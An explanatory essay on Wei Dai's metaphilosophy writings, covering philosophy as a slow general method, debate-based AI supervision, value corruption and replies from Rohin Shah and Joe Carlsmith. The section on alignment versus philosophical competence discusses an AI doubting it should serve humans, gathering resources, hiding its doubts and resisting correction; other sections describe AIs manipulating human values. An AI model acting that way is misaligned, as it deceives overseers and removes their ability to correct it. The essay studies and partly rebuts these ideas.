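# Wei Dai's "Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy" and the case that AI must do philosophy well

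## What the post says philosophy is

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people should go about solving philosophical problems. Metaphilosophers ask about philosophy what philosophers of science ask about physics or biology, including what the method is, why it works when it does, and whether anyone could do it better. Some writers on AI safety have taken up the subject because, if machines come to make large decisions on humanity's behalf, some of those decisions will depend on questions that no science has settled, such as which creatures can suffer and how much their suffering counts.

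Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency. The research organisation Forethought also credits him with long-standing work on AI safety, metaphilosophy and decision theory (the theory of rational choice) in *Could AI help solve philosophy*. He writes in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) that he came to metaphilosophy at about 35, after science, the philosophy of science, probability theory and decision theory.

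In February 2019 Wei Dai published *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. He opens by claiming that a powerful AI, or a joint civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably waste most of the value the future could have held if wrong philosophical ideas guided it. He sees solving metaphilosophy as one way to avoid this. He had raised the idea at least as early as 2010, in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. There he wrote that to build an AI friendly to humans, people seem to have to either solve most of the outstanding problems of philosophy themselves or work out what philosophy is and how to program a machine to do it. Either way, they would have decades rather than centuries. He was not optimistic, but he thought the second option looked slightly easier, or at least that fewer people had tried it.

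Some writers call the skill at stake "metaphilosophical competence". Wei Dai avoids the phrase. He uses "metaphilosophy" for the field of study and "philosophical competence" for how good a person or an AI is at solving philosophical problems. He often mentions the two together because he thinks solving metaphilosophy is the best way to make AIs philosophically competent.

### From confusing questions to metaphilosophy

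Wei Dai gives seven descriptions of philosophy, which he treats as connected views of one thing. The first and plainest is that philosophy is what people do when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions for which they have no established method. Whether an insect's pain matters is a philosophical question in this sense, because nobody has a procedure for settling it. Whether a very large number is prime may be a hard question, but it isn't a philosophical one, because anyone with enough patience can follow a procedure that settles it.

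A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* had already described philosophy as roughly the study of confusing questions, which leave philosophy once they stop being confusing. For example, physics was once called natural philosophy, and economics grew out of moral philosophy. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* starts from the same definition. This definition partly explains why philosophy has a reputation for getting nowhere, since its successes are reclassified as other fields.

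Wei Dai thinks some questions confuse people because they involve what machine learning calls distributional shift, a change that presents a learner with cases unlike those it trained on. Learning systems tend to handle such cases badly, and he judged that those of 2019 still gave answers, but ones close to random. People "sometimes" notice that a case is strange, and feel confused instead of confidently applying old habits to it. One of his examples is "Torture vs Dust Specks", which asks whether fifty years of torture for one person is worse than a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Another is whether moral concern should extend to insects, or to programs that learn from reward. Neither evolution nor upbringing gave anyone practice with such cases. On this view, confusion is a useful warning, and philosophical reasoning can then "potentially" help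 people generalise correctly and reach a principled answer.

Wei Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* was mainly about how odd it is that people can do philosophy at all. He pointed to the history of probability, in which people went from having no concept of it to expected value, subjective probability and Bayesian updating (the standard rule for revising degrees of belief on new evidence), and then to reasons for suspecting that even these are wrong or incomplete. Foragers and farmers had no obvious use for this ability. Wei Dai listed three possible explanations without choosing between them: almost any mind would have philosophical ability, evolution produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else, or humans were simply lucky. The answer matters for building AI, because a capable machine will probably pick up the ability without special effort if almost any mind has it, but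 probably won't if humans were lucky.

Philosophy can be used on cases nobody prepared for, so it has no obvious limit, and Wei Dai next suggests that it may be a fully general way of solving problems. He offers little support for this beyond saying that he sees no reason to think otherwise. He says more about how slow philosophy is. A person working alone has little chance of reaching justified confidence on many philosophical problems in a lifetime, and humanity has worked on some of them for thousands of years without a final answer. So people seem to have a general method for dealing with distributional shift, but they remain vulnerable to it because the method is too slow to keep up.

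It makes sense to use a slow, general tool to make fast, specialized ones, and Wei Dai thinks people have historically done this with philosophy. They stopped using it to settle scientific questions one at a time and used it to work out how science should settle them. They did the same for mathematics, through logic and the philosophy of mathematics, and for practical choices, through decision theory. The remaining step is to apply philosophy to itself. His own career followed the same steps. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* he describes each move as the obvious next one, and guesses that each time, 90 to 99 percent of the people who had come that far with him did not follow.

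When a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* asked what it would mean to solve metaphilosophy, Wei Dai answered that he imagines understanding what people do, or should do, when they "do philosophy" at least as well as people now understand what doing mathematics or science consists of. This standard is demanding but not absurd, because meeting it would take an account of philosophy's method, and one can describe a method without knowing everything it could discover, as with the scientific method.

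### Complexity and debate

The next two descriptions concern how hard philosophy is, in terms borrowed from computer science. A problem's computational complexity is how the resources needed to solve it, such as time or memory, grow with the problem's size. Wei Dai reasons that if philosophy can solve every problem in some very large class, its own complexity must be at least as high as that of the hardest problem in the class. He allows for different measures of complexity, such as computer time, the time a person or a whole civilisation would need, or the number of rounds of debate.

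Debate in this sense is a proposal for supervising AI, from *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who is weaker than either of them, and the judge picks the winner. To find out how much debate could help a weak judge, the paper examines which questions it would settle if both debaters played perfectly and the judge were limited to polynomial time, meaning that the judge's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

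In a single-round debate, one debater makes one statement and the judge checks it. This covers the class NP, the questions for which a true "yes" has a short proof. For example, if the question is whether there is a route through forty towns shorter than 1,000 kilometres, the debater names a route and the judge adds up the distances.

A judge can settle harder questions when a debater's opponent can reply. Suppose the question is whether a long logical formula has an equivalent of fewer than fifty symbols. One debater writes down a short formula, the other looks for a case in which the two formulas differ, and the judge only has to test that case. The answer is "yes" if *there is* a short formula that matches the long one in *every* case. This alternation between "there is" and "every" puts the question on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level is NP. Each further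 round adds an alternation and moves the debate up a level, so a fixed number of rounds corresponds to a fixed level. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Wei Dai compares mathematics to the complexity class NP because a proof can settle any dispute, perhaps after a couple more rounds in which people find and fix its flaws. Philosophy as traditionally practised looks to him like an endless exchange of arguments and counterarguments, and potentially no fixed number of rounds would settle all of it. He adds that this weakens the familiar complaint that philosophers never finish, since a very general but very slow method would look roughly like interminable argument from outside.

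A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gave a good explanation of where the difference might come from. Mathematicians can break a proof into small, easily checked steps that follow from agreed axioms. Philosophers work on problems for which nobody has found axioms, so any step they propose may be refuted by an argument no one has thought of yet. That argument may be refuted in turn, and each round of debate adds another layer. Once somebody finds axioms and states the problem precisely, it becomes part of mathematics.

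All this is an analogy rather than a proof, and Wei Dai himself puts "computational complexity class" in quotation marks. Nobody has a formal statement of "all philosophical problems" that could be placed on the ladder. The theorems also assume that the judge applies the same test throughout, while in philosophy a good argument can change what people accept as a good argument. Wei Dai includes this feature in a three-part model of philosophical reasoning later in the post. Finally, "no fixed number of rounds" is true of PSPACE, where longer questions need longer debates and the supervision scheme still works in principle, but it would also be true of far harder problems.

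### A machine that may change its answer

The last description does point to something far worse. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem by printing an answer and stopping. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a general Turing machine, which need never stop and can edit what it has printed. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the answer left after the last one is correct.

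The halting problem shows what this freedom buys. The task is to determine, for any given program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary machine can do this for every program. A general Turing machine can:

1. It writes "no".
2. It simulates the program, one step after another.
3. If the program halts, it changes the answer to "yes".

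If the program never halts, the output stays "no", which is correct. So the machine revises its output at most once and always ends up correct. But no general test can tell whether a "no" after a billion steps is final. If one existed, an ordinary machine could run it alongside the simulation to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Here, at least, a "yes" is final. With some other problems, we can't tell when an answer is final. Suppose we want to find the longest running time of any program that has at most 100 characters, takes no input and eventually halts. A general Turing machine can run all such programs in parallel and keep recording the longest run completed so far. Because there are finitely many of these programs, the machine eventually stops revising its figure. The last figure is right, but we can't tell from the output that it is the last.

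Philosophy seems to Wei Dai to work much like this. People keep changing their minds, or adjusting their degrees of belief, as new arguments arrive, and they never really know when they have reached the right answer. According to one commenter, philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief for 2,300 years, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. As with the machine's output tape, a long period without change did not mean that the answer was final. The philosopher Kevin Kelly has a theory of inquiry under these conditions. As a commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* summarised it, Kelly observes that inductive reasoners must change their minds several times on the way to the truth, and proposes that they should aim to do so as few times as possible.

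Comparing philosophy to a general Turing machine is a stronger claim than comparing it to debate. An ordinary computer can eventually solve every problem in PSPACE, but none can solve the halting problem. If philosophy contains questions that hard, debates whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question would not be enough to answer them. The comparison also implies that philosophy converges on right answers, as a Turing machine that solves a problem does by definition, but nobody has shown that philosophy converges on anything. Wei Dai's practical proposals, to protect the human process or to copy it, make sense only if it does.

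### Objections from the comments

One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* thought that confusion needed no special theory. On this view, a Bayesian agent with a wide prior (one that gives some weight to many possibilities) is "confused" when new evidence makes its beliefs more spread out, and the feeling is useful because it prompts the agent to explore more. The commenter's example was a coin that lands heads 1,000 times and then tails once. If the agent begins by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, the tail does raise the standard deviation of its belief about the bias, from about 0.0010 to about 0.0014. About 400 more heads would bring it back down.

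That models confusion well when the truth is among the possibilities the agent already has in mind. But if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the same agent becomes ever more certain that the bias is one half, and offers even odds on every flip. A person would have been puzzled after a dozen flips. Another commenter replied that people who meet something complicated suspect they have conflated two variables and try to separate them, which fits this case better.

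A wider prior that includes patterns would cover the alternating coin. But Wei Dai had argued in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that the same problem recurs even with the universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a Turing machine can compute. An agent with this prior, he said, could never realise that the prior is wrong, or that Bayesian updating is sometimes the wrong thing to do. This will persuade only readers who agree that the prior is wrong. A simpler difficulty is that "Torture vs Dust Specks" offers no new evidence to update on, since the reader knows all the facts from the start and is still confused.

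One commenter complained more bluntly that philosophy does not answer questions at all. They wrote that philosophers are good at asking questions, and at separating out a manageable piece of a big one for some science to work on, but "absolutely suck at finding answers". Someone who practises philosophy objected that other disciplines break away from it, so physics is largely the philosophy of matter and its answers count as philosophy's. The critic liked this description but still thought that science answers the problems philosophy supplies. Another commenter thought that philosophers propose answers all the time but fail to convince one another. Physicists are better at reaching a temporary consensus, this commenter added, but that is no use unless the consensus is right.

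Philosophy's recent record of producing new fields is mixed. When a reader of the 2010 post asked how many productive fields had split off from philosophy in recent times, one person replied that there had been none in 30 years and arguably none in 150. Others named psychology, which was still half argument about souls in William James's textbook, and mathematical logic, which had completed its separation by about 1930. They also named the logics of necessity and knowledge, which Saul Kripke gave a solid foundation around 1960 and computer scientists now use. Kripke was a philosopher, and he did more than divide up the question. The critic had allowed for such people, citing Russell and Wittgenstein on truth tables, but treated them as polymaths who happened to do both jobs. The disagreement is then mostly about what to call philosophy. Timothy Williamson, who regards philosophy as one science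 among others, would presumably reject the division of labour altogether. Wei Dai needs only the claim that some human skill gets people from a confusing question to a workable method, and the critic's own examples support that.

The objection to the complexity argument is harder to answer. A commenter wrote that philosophy's task is to figure out how to solve the meta problem, not to solve all the individual problems or the worst of them. A discipline that finds methods need not be as complex as the hardest problem those methods solve. For example, a competent programmer can in an afternoon write a program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, though no computer could finish the search.

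This does break the link between philosophy as a maker of methods and philosophy as a process of very high complexity. Wei Dai had drawn the complexity from a different description, the one he supported least, in which philosophy can work through any problem directly but slowly. He has a better defence available, because a method is of little use until somebody has reason to trust it, and establishing that can be harder than using the method. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs some other program for *n* steps, and reports whether it has stopped. Each run is quick, but knowing that the report will be "not yet" for every *n* means knowing that the other program never halts, and no general procedure can establish that. Philosophers of science face a similar problem with induction, which people used successfully for centuries before anyone tried to justify it, and which Wei Dai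 thinks nobody has yet formalised properly.

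## Wei Dai's case that AI must be good at philosophy

On the day he published *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai also posted *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), in which he explains why people who build AI should care about any of this. In outline, he argues:

1. A good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and people find these questions hard.
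2. There are only a few known ways to get them right once powerful AI exists.
3. Human failings, competition and poor coordination make it likely that something will go wrong along each of these ways.
4. So the target that AI developers have to hit is even smaller than it looks.

He had already defended the first premise in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), where he argued that an AI with power over much of the universe would need moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are worth creating, and that moral philosophy depends on answers about minds and consciousness. The AI would also need decision theory, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of mathematics, or it could go on making bad decisions forever.

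The premise leaves open how right the answers have to be. A commenter on the 2019 post suggested that it might be fairly easy to do philosophy well enough for a pretty good future, even if the best possible future is out of reach. Wei Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of this. For example, people might gain a lot by influencing universes bigger or richer than ours, but if that is impossible, they lose nothing by never understanding it. But he didn't think anyone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should rely on being lucky. The commenter then accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as proof that the future is doomed without it. This weaker reading is easier to defend, because Wei Dai doesn't estimate how much worse a typical philosophical mistake would make the future.

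Another commenter called the second premise an argument from lack of imagination. Wei Dai replied that he had only listed the ways he and others had thought of, and that a problem is probably hard if people have worked on it for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult. The commenter agreed that this was some evidence, but offered a counterexample from physics. Soviet physicists rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because of an apparently unavoidable flaw called the Landau pole. That approach later produced the most precise theory in physics, which is still mathematically inconsistent. Perhaps AI developers can also succeed without resolving every philosophical difficulty. But physicists could check their predictions against experiments, and Wei Dai worries that philosophers have no similar check.

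### Five routes to a good outcome

Wei Dai lists five ways for AI to go right in this respect, assuming that everything else about it goes well:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that in, so that the AI can solve philosophical problems on its own.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do it.
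4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before space colonisation. A long reflection follows, in which humans spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AIs.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users, and enough users care about philosophy. The AIs keep these users safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have worked out the answers.

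He thought of the first three himself. Other people suggested the long reflection and corrigible AI, which made him slightly more optimistic.

Solving all philosophical problems in advance is hard because philosophers are slow. As Wei Dai pointed out in 2013, the builders would also have to anticipate every one the AI might meet until the end of the universe. They can foresee some, such as how an agent should reason if someone can copy it, but they can't know which ones they have missed.

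Wei Dai describes two kinds of AI that could do their own philosophy. The builders of a white-box metaphilosophical AI understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm, while the builders of a black-box metaphilosophical AI don't, and have it draw on the minds of human philosophers instead. In intermediate cases, the builders understand philosophy partly and let the AI learn the rest from people.

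Wei Dai mainly objects to the black box because it's hard to test or debug something you don't understand. Some black-box designs, including one by Paul Christiano, also seemed to need superhuman power before they could do any philosophy, since simulating philosophers takes enormous computing resources. Nobody could safely test such an AI beforehand, and it was unclear what would stop it from causing a disaster in the meantime. A commenter answered that the box would contain only people, and that engineers could test brain emulations (detailed computer copies of human brains) in the usual way before any AI relied on them. Wei Dai was fairly convinced by someone else's argument that cruder copies, or AI inspired by the brain, would probably arrive first, in which case an AI that waited for faithful copies would come too late.

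As in 2010, he leaned towards the white-box approach, but nobody had made visible progress on it. In 2013 he concluded that people probably couldn't solve these problems with high confidence until they became significantly smarter, and he suggested looking into ways to raise human intelligence first.

The long reflection depends on worldwide agreement to stop, which is hard to get while countries and companies compete. Wei Dai thinks that people will probably need at least a hundred years, and that for strategic purposes this isn't very different from thousands or millions.

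Wei Dai told Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was most hopeful about corrigible AI, that this route depends on the people in charge of the AI. He argued that if AI companies compete for customers, their AIs will have to do what customers want, including customers who care nothing about philosophy or risk. If the AIs answer to the companies instead, a few people gain tremendous power, which could corrupt them. Another commenter noted that if everyone can do as they like with their share of the universe, everyone might be horrified by what someone else is doing.

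In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wei Dai added a reason why obedient AI assistants might not help much with philosophy. The tree of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it they need to explore to solve a given problem. Even philosophers who have read the same literature disagree about what follows from it. AIs could extend the tree quickly, but they might explore the wrong branches or write more than anyone can read in time. Many people would then be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions too.

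### Value corruption

Wei Dai's deepest doubt about corrigible AI is that it could change the values of the people it obeys. He had described this problem, value corruption, in December 2018. He noted that learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs designed to make them fail. Invisible changes to a photograph of a panda can make an image classifier label it a gibbon. Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust.

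Well-meaning AIs could accidentally corrupt people's values. They could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that their moral development can't keep up. They could invent temptations much stronger than today's video games and social media. An AI that tries hard to find out what a person most wants is in effect searching for whatever that person can't resist. And an AI asked for help with a moral question might sincerely offer an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

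Other AIs could deliberately corrupt people's values, for their owners' benefit or their own, and Wei Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage. An AI can check whether it has manipulated someone by seeing whether the person now accepts the intended values, so it can easily learn to manipulate better. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People who are certain of their values can have their AIs block every message that might change those values, but people who are unsure would also lose arguments they need.

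One commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong, since they seem to be the standard by which we judge everything else. Wei Dai answered that a person's values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations. Outside it, people's reactions are close to random, and it doesn't seem right to treat those reactions as what people really want. This will not persuade someone who thinks that a person's values are simply whatever that person now cares about. Wei Dai grants that humans have some protection, because intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other and leave a person confused when they disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and he offers Nazism and cults as cases in which mere humans have got past this defence.

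A change in someone's values is corruption, rather than growth, if they would reject it on careful reflection. Recognising corruption therefore takes some understanding of what good reflection is, which is a metaphilosophical question. If people solved metaphilosophy well enough, an AI could separate good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Wei Dai's other technical proposal is for the AI to repair the damage afterwards by consulting idealised, unmanipulated versions of humans.

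### Protecting the human process or imitating it

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai considers two stopgaps for the time before someone solves metaphilosophy. Both rest on his comparison of human philosophy to a general Turing machine, which may keep revising its answer. If people owned such a machine and had no other way to solve some very important problems, they would want to work out how it operates and make many copies. If they couldn't, they would put many layers of protection around the one they had.

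Protecting human philosophy could mean stopping technological progress, by global agreement or because one group is powerful enough to impose it. It could also mean building AIs that take their final goals from simulated humans living in a safe virtual environment. Wei Dai imagines some of the best philosophers and AI researchers working there under good rules and with no time pressure, free to hand parts of the work over to other methods. He doesn't have the details but doesn't expect them to be hugely difficult.

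The alternative is to imitate the process by training a machine learning system on philosophers' observable behavior. Wei Dai sees two problems with this. If some of what drives philosophers can't be observed, the system may be unable to learn it. And without understanding the original process, nobody can tell whether the imitation is good enough, or whether it will eventually settle on different answers.

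As a check, a commenter proposed that researchers build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, test them on human reasoning left out of their training, and compare them with one another. The researchers would act only on answers that most of the models found acceptable and not disastrous. Wei Dai thought this could work but was much riskier than protecting the human process or solving metaphilosophy, because all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had yet discovered. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't share a blind spot, and models that learn from the same human writing could easily share one.

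### A three-part model of philosophical reasoning

To show why imitation is hard, Wei Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- A: propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- B: evaluate the ones that already exist.
- C: update a hidden state, in light of past ideas and arguments, that changes how one does A and B.

Wei Dai sees some chance that developers could succeed by training a machine learning model to approximate only B, which might not be too difficult, and then using a standard search algorithm to find whatever the trained evaluator scores highest. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that dropping A and C won't end in disaster, especially in the long run. He also thinks both are very hard or impossible for machine learning to capture, because there are too few examples of people having new philosophical ideas to learn A from, and nobody can observe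 the hidden state in C.

Wei Dai doesn't work through an example, but Gettier's 1963 attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief can serve as one. Suppose that in 1962 someone had trained an evaluator on everything philosophers had written about knowledge. The evaluator would probably have given high scores to better statements of this theory, such as those with a more careful account of justification, because philosophers had been praising those. A search for the highest score would then have produced an excellent version of the old theory.

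In 1963 Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for, and knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but few people would call it knowledge.

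Thinking of this case was an example of A, and seeing that it refuted the theory was an example of B. C happened afterwards, as philosophers got into the habit of testing every definition of knowledge against invented cases, and some, including Timothy Williamson, eventually stopped trying to define knowledge in terms of belief. An evaluator trained in 1962 could not have learned these standards, because nobody held them yet.

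The written record even contained a similar case. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Russell used it to show that a true belief isn't always knowledge, and hardly anyone thought it threatened the usual theory. So an evaluator could have learned from the record that such examples don't matter much.

But Gettier's first readers had learned from the same record, and most of them quickly accepted his counterexamples, using judgment they already had before 1963. An evaluator that had learned how people react to particular cases, and not just which papers they admire, might have accepted the counterexamples too. The example therefore supports Wei Dai's worry about dropping A and C more than it supports any worry about B. His point about the lack of data for A is weaker now, because language models can propose any number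 of philosophical arguments, whether or not the arguments are good.

### Whether metaphilosophy can come first

Several commenters on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* doubted that moving from philosophy to metaphilosophy makes anything easier. One wrote that we would be sceptical of somebody who couldn't understand mathematics and proposed to work on metamathematics instead.

Another commenter made this objection more carefully, arguing that people must already know a great deal about a hard philosophical problem, or about its class of problems, to believe that some computation would solve it. People could walk long before they could program a robot to walk, and they discovered electricity without a philosophy of science that explains how a reasoner could have discovered it. The commenter therefore expected philosophers to make large advances first on ordinary problems in decision theory,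 metaphysics and epistemology. They might then notice that a few methods had produced many of their solutions, and find philosophical reasons to trust those methods on new problems. These methods would amount to a solution to metaphilosophy.

Wei Dai thought their positions were close, but that there were other plausible ways to get there. A class of problems can be easier to understand than a single problem in it. For example, a programmer who gives an AI a good decision theory may understand little about the complicated decisions the AI goes on to make. He also replied that people already know how to do philosophy, though very slowly, just as they know how to walk. This shows that the skill exists and can be studied. But it gives little reason to expect the study to be quick, since engineers struggled to build walking robots even though people could already walk.

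Dai doesn't expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before someone builds an AI as capable as a human, and he wrote in the same discussion that he had never meant to suggest otherwise. He called the work a "small-chance-of-high-return kind of situation". He added that someone has to try, if only to produce evidence that the problem is hard, because he didn't know how else to convince people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress. He didn't expect this evidence to be very persuasive, so he counted it as another small chance of a high return.

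### AI-drawn hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), Wei Dai compared the danger that AI would fall behind in philosophy to the trouble image generators had with hands. They could produce beautiful landscapes, but they also produced hands with six fingers or two thumbs. He had seen several explanations, including that hands take many poses, that training sets contained too few good pictures of them, and that the hands in many pictures were tiny or partly hidden.

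He thought philosophy had similar problems. There is little high-quality philosophy to train on, it makes up a small share of the data, and much of what people label "philosophy" doesn't help. But hands are an easier problem, because anyone can see at a glance that a hand is wrong, developers can take more photographs, and people understand how hands work. He complained that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on its philosophical reasoning.

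AI-generated hands have since become much better, as he acknowledged in a later comment. This fits his comparison, because he had said hands were not a very hard problem in the long run. It also means the comparison now depends entirely on the advantages that philosophy lacks.

One commenter asked why developers couldn't train AI to do philosophy as they train it in other skills, using the existing literature and human feedback. The commenter also expected people to notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and not to hand it power. Wei Dai answered that he was uncertain about most of this, and that the uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. For example, people might use new technology to lock in their present values to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. By contrast, he thought people could probably recover from bad economic policies.

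### A conflict between alignment and philosophical competence

Wei Dai's main hope, apart from a lasting pause in AI development, had been for AIs that were both aligned with humans and very good at philosophy. In December 2025 he argued that these two aims may conflict. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true, is unsolved, so an AI that is good at philosophy should be uncertain about it. On some plausible metaethical views, serving humans is not always right. If there are objective moral truths, an AI should presumably follow them even when humans want something else. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after long reflection, the AI's real values may differ from ours.

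Wei Dai therefore reasons that an AI that thinks clearly about this would not be certain that it should serve humans. It might prefer to gather useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until someone has settled the question. Developers who train it to be reliably aligned would be penalising it for good philosophical reasoning. The AI might come to deny that there are moral truths, because that fits best with serving humans. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values, or it might learn to hide its doubts. He sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, since a corrigible AI would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong.

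A reader replied that the argument seems to treat an AI as a single natural agent, and that developers could split the work. One system could do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent. Another could use that research to plan strategy for people or institutions. Others could simply follow instructions. The reader was unsure whether the conflict would return in some form. It might do so in the strategic system, which would have to understand the philosophical results to use them and might then apply them to itself.

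Wei Dai also makes the step from uncertainty to independence sound stronger than it is. An AI that is unsure about ethics should also be unsure whether its training gave it good values and judgement, which is a reason to let humans correct it. He described the argument as a recent realisation and didn't yet know how far it should change his mind.

### Why he wants a pause

In 2026 Fin Moorhouse of Forethought interviewed Wei Dai about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical views or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. In his forum comments, Wei Dai is doubtful about institutions. Replying to a proposal for public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, he pointed out that people disagree about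 which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack both the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. In his view, fixing this would take at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

Judging from the history of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, Wei Dai thinks this could take decades, and he wants a pause in AI development to make time for it. Someone objected that a pause might do ten times as much good later, once AI can help with the work. Wei Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would create the machinery and the precedent for another, and that people could use the time to work on metaphilosophy and on making the next AIs better at philosophy. If they wait, he expects AIs to speed up science, coding and the manipulation of humans much more than philosophy.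 AIs could even slow philosophy down if they are better at persuading people of bad ideas than at finding good ones. He conceded that if the world has the will for only one short pause, it's unclear when to use it. Another critic thought no achievable pause would be long enough to matter.

When someone asked what he would do if there were no pause, Wei Dai said he had come to think humans were terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, and that good strategic advice from AI might matter even more than philosophical competence. He would start by asking the AI which questions he should be asking it. While writing this reply, he also thought of a point against his comparison with hands: AI could conceivably speed up philosophy much more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. He wasn't sure what followed from this.

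## The case against solving metaphilosophy first

In 2019, Rohin Shah suggested to Wei Dai that AI might speed up philosophy more than science. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Shah agreed that philosophical difficulty was a real problem and that almost nobody was working on it, but he thought people could probably postpone working on it until they had corrigible AI. In a draft for his newsletter, he wrote that he was most optimistic that this approach would "just work", as long as enough of the AI's overseers cared about getting philosophy right. Whether they would care seemed to him a question about humans rather than AI.

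### Working on philosophy with a corrigible AI

Shah expected careful overseers to worry about their values drifting, because many people already do. If they tell a corrigible AI about this worry, it will try not to corrupt those values. He was much less sure what to do about people who deliberately corrupt other people's values, but he saw that as a problem of incentives, which policy work might solve. If solving metaphilosophy is the best approach, the overseers and the AI can attempt it together, which should be easier than doing it now.

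Wei Dai objected that in a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI might have to ask its overseer about many things, and that the questions themselves could corrupt the overseer. For example, an AI might ask a grieving man whether he wants it to imitate his dead wife. Even if he had never wanted this before, he can't unhear the offer.

Shah answered that such a question would presumably also corrupt someone who thought of it unprompted, so AI isn't the source of the problem. But an AI could think of far more such questions than a person ever would. Shah also suggested that the AI could help its overseer develop a theory of value corruption, and hold back risky questions until the theory was ready. This works only if the AI can tell which questions are risky before it has the theory. It could reduce the risk by asking almost nothing, but then it would have to make many decisions without its overseer.

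They also disagreed about whether the work can wait. Wei Dai argued that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much either. Shah replied that if metaphilosophy is too hard for AI to help with, that will be true whether or not anyone works on it now, and he saw no argument for the claim that AI can't help because people didn't try earlier. But metaphilosophy might instead need decades of human thought that AI can't shorten much, in which case an early start is valuable. Wei Dai made a similar point about his plan to repair people's values by consulting idealised humans, saying that any corruption that happens before the AI adopts the plan will probably stay.

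Shah gave several reasons for thinking that philosophy might be no harder to automate than science. Humans can "just barely" make philosophical progress and other animals can't make any, so there may be more room for improvement. He expected AIs to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans. The internet also has plenty of philosophical writing, while scientists have to run slow experiments that produce little data. He called some of these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

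Wei Dai replied that scientists and engineers have probably written at least ten times as much as philosophers. More importantly, they can test their ideas, and even a few experiments make research much less likely to go "off the rails", so developers can push AI harder in science than in philosophy. He also asked how anyone who hadn't solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI that seemed to be helping with philosophy really was. Shah called this a strong argument for Wei Dai's position.

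By then Shah had removed the optimistic claim from his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it, though he was still optimistic. His best argument was that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has put people in situations they handle badly. But he noticed that if our ancestors' values had become corrupted along the way, we wouldn't see it as corruption.

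Wei Dai showed that nobody should count on corrigible AI to handle philosophy, but not that people should work on metaphilosophy instead, and he said he wasn't against work on corrigibility. He granted that he would worry about human failings even if AI didn't exist, though philosophy would then have a better chance of keeping up with technology. Shah thought their main disagreement was about whether a corrigible AI could help with hard philosophical problems, which nobody could test in 2019.

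### Carlsmith's case for taking the next few steps

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) starts from a position much closer to Wei Dai's. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He too thinks that people use philosophy to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that AIs will have to do a lot of this.

He uses "human-like" philosophy to mean the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because some questions, such as whether it's acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, may have no correct answer. People may still care a great deal that an AI extends their moral ideas the way they would, even if they can't explain how they would do it.

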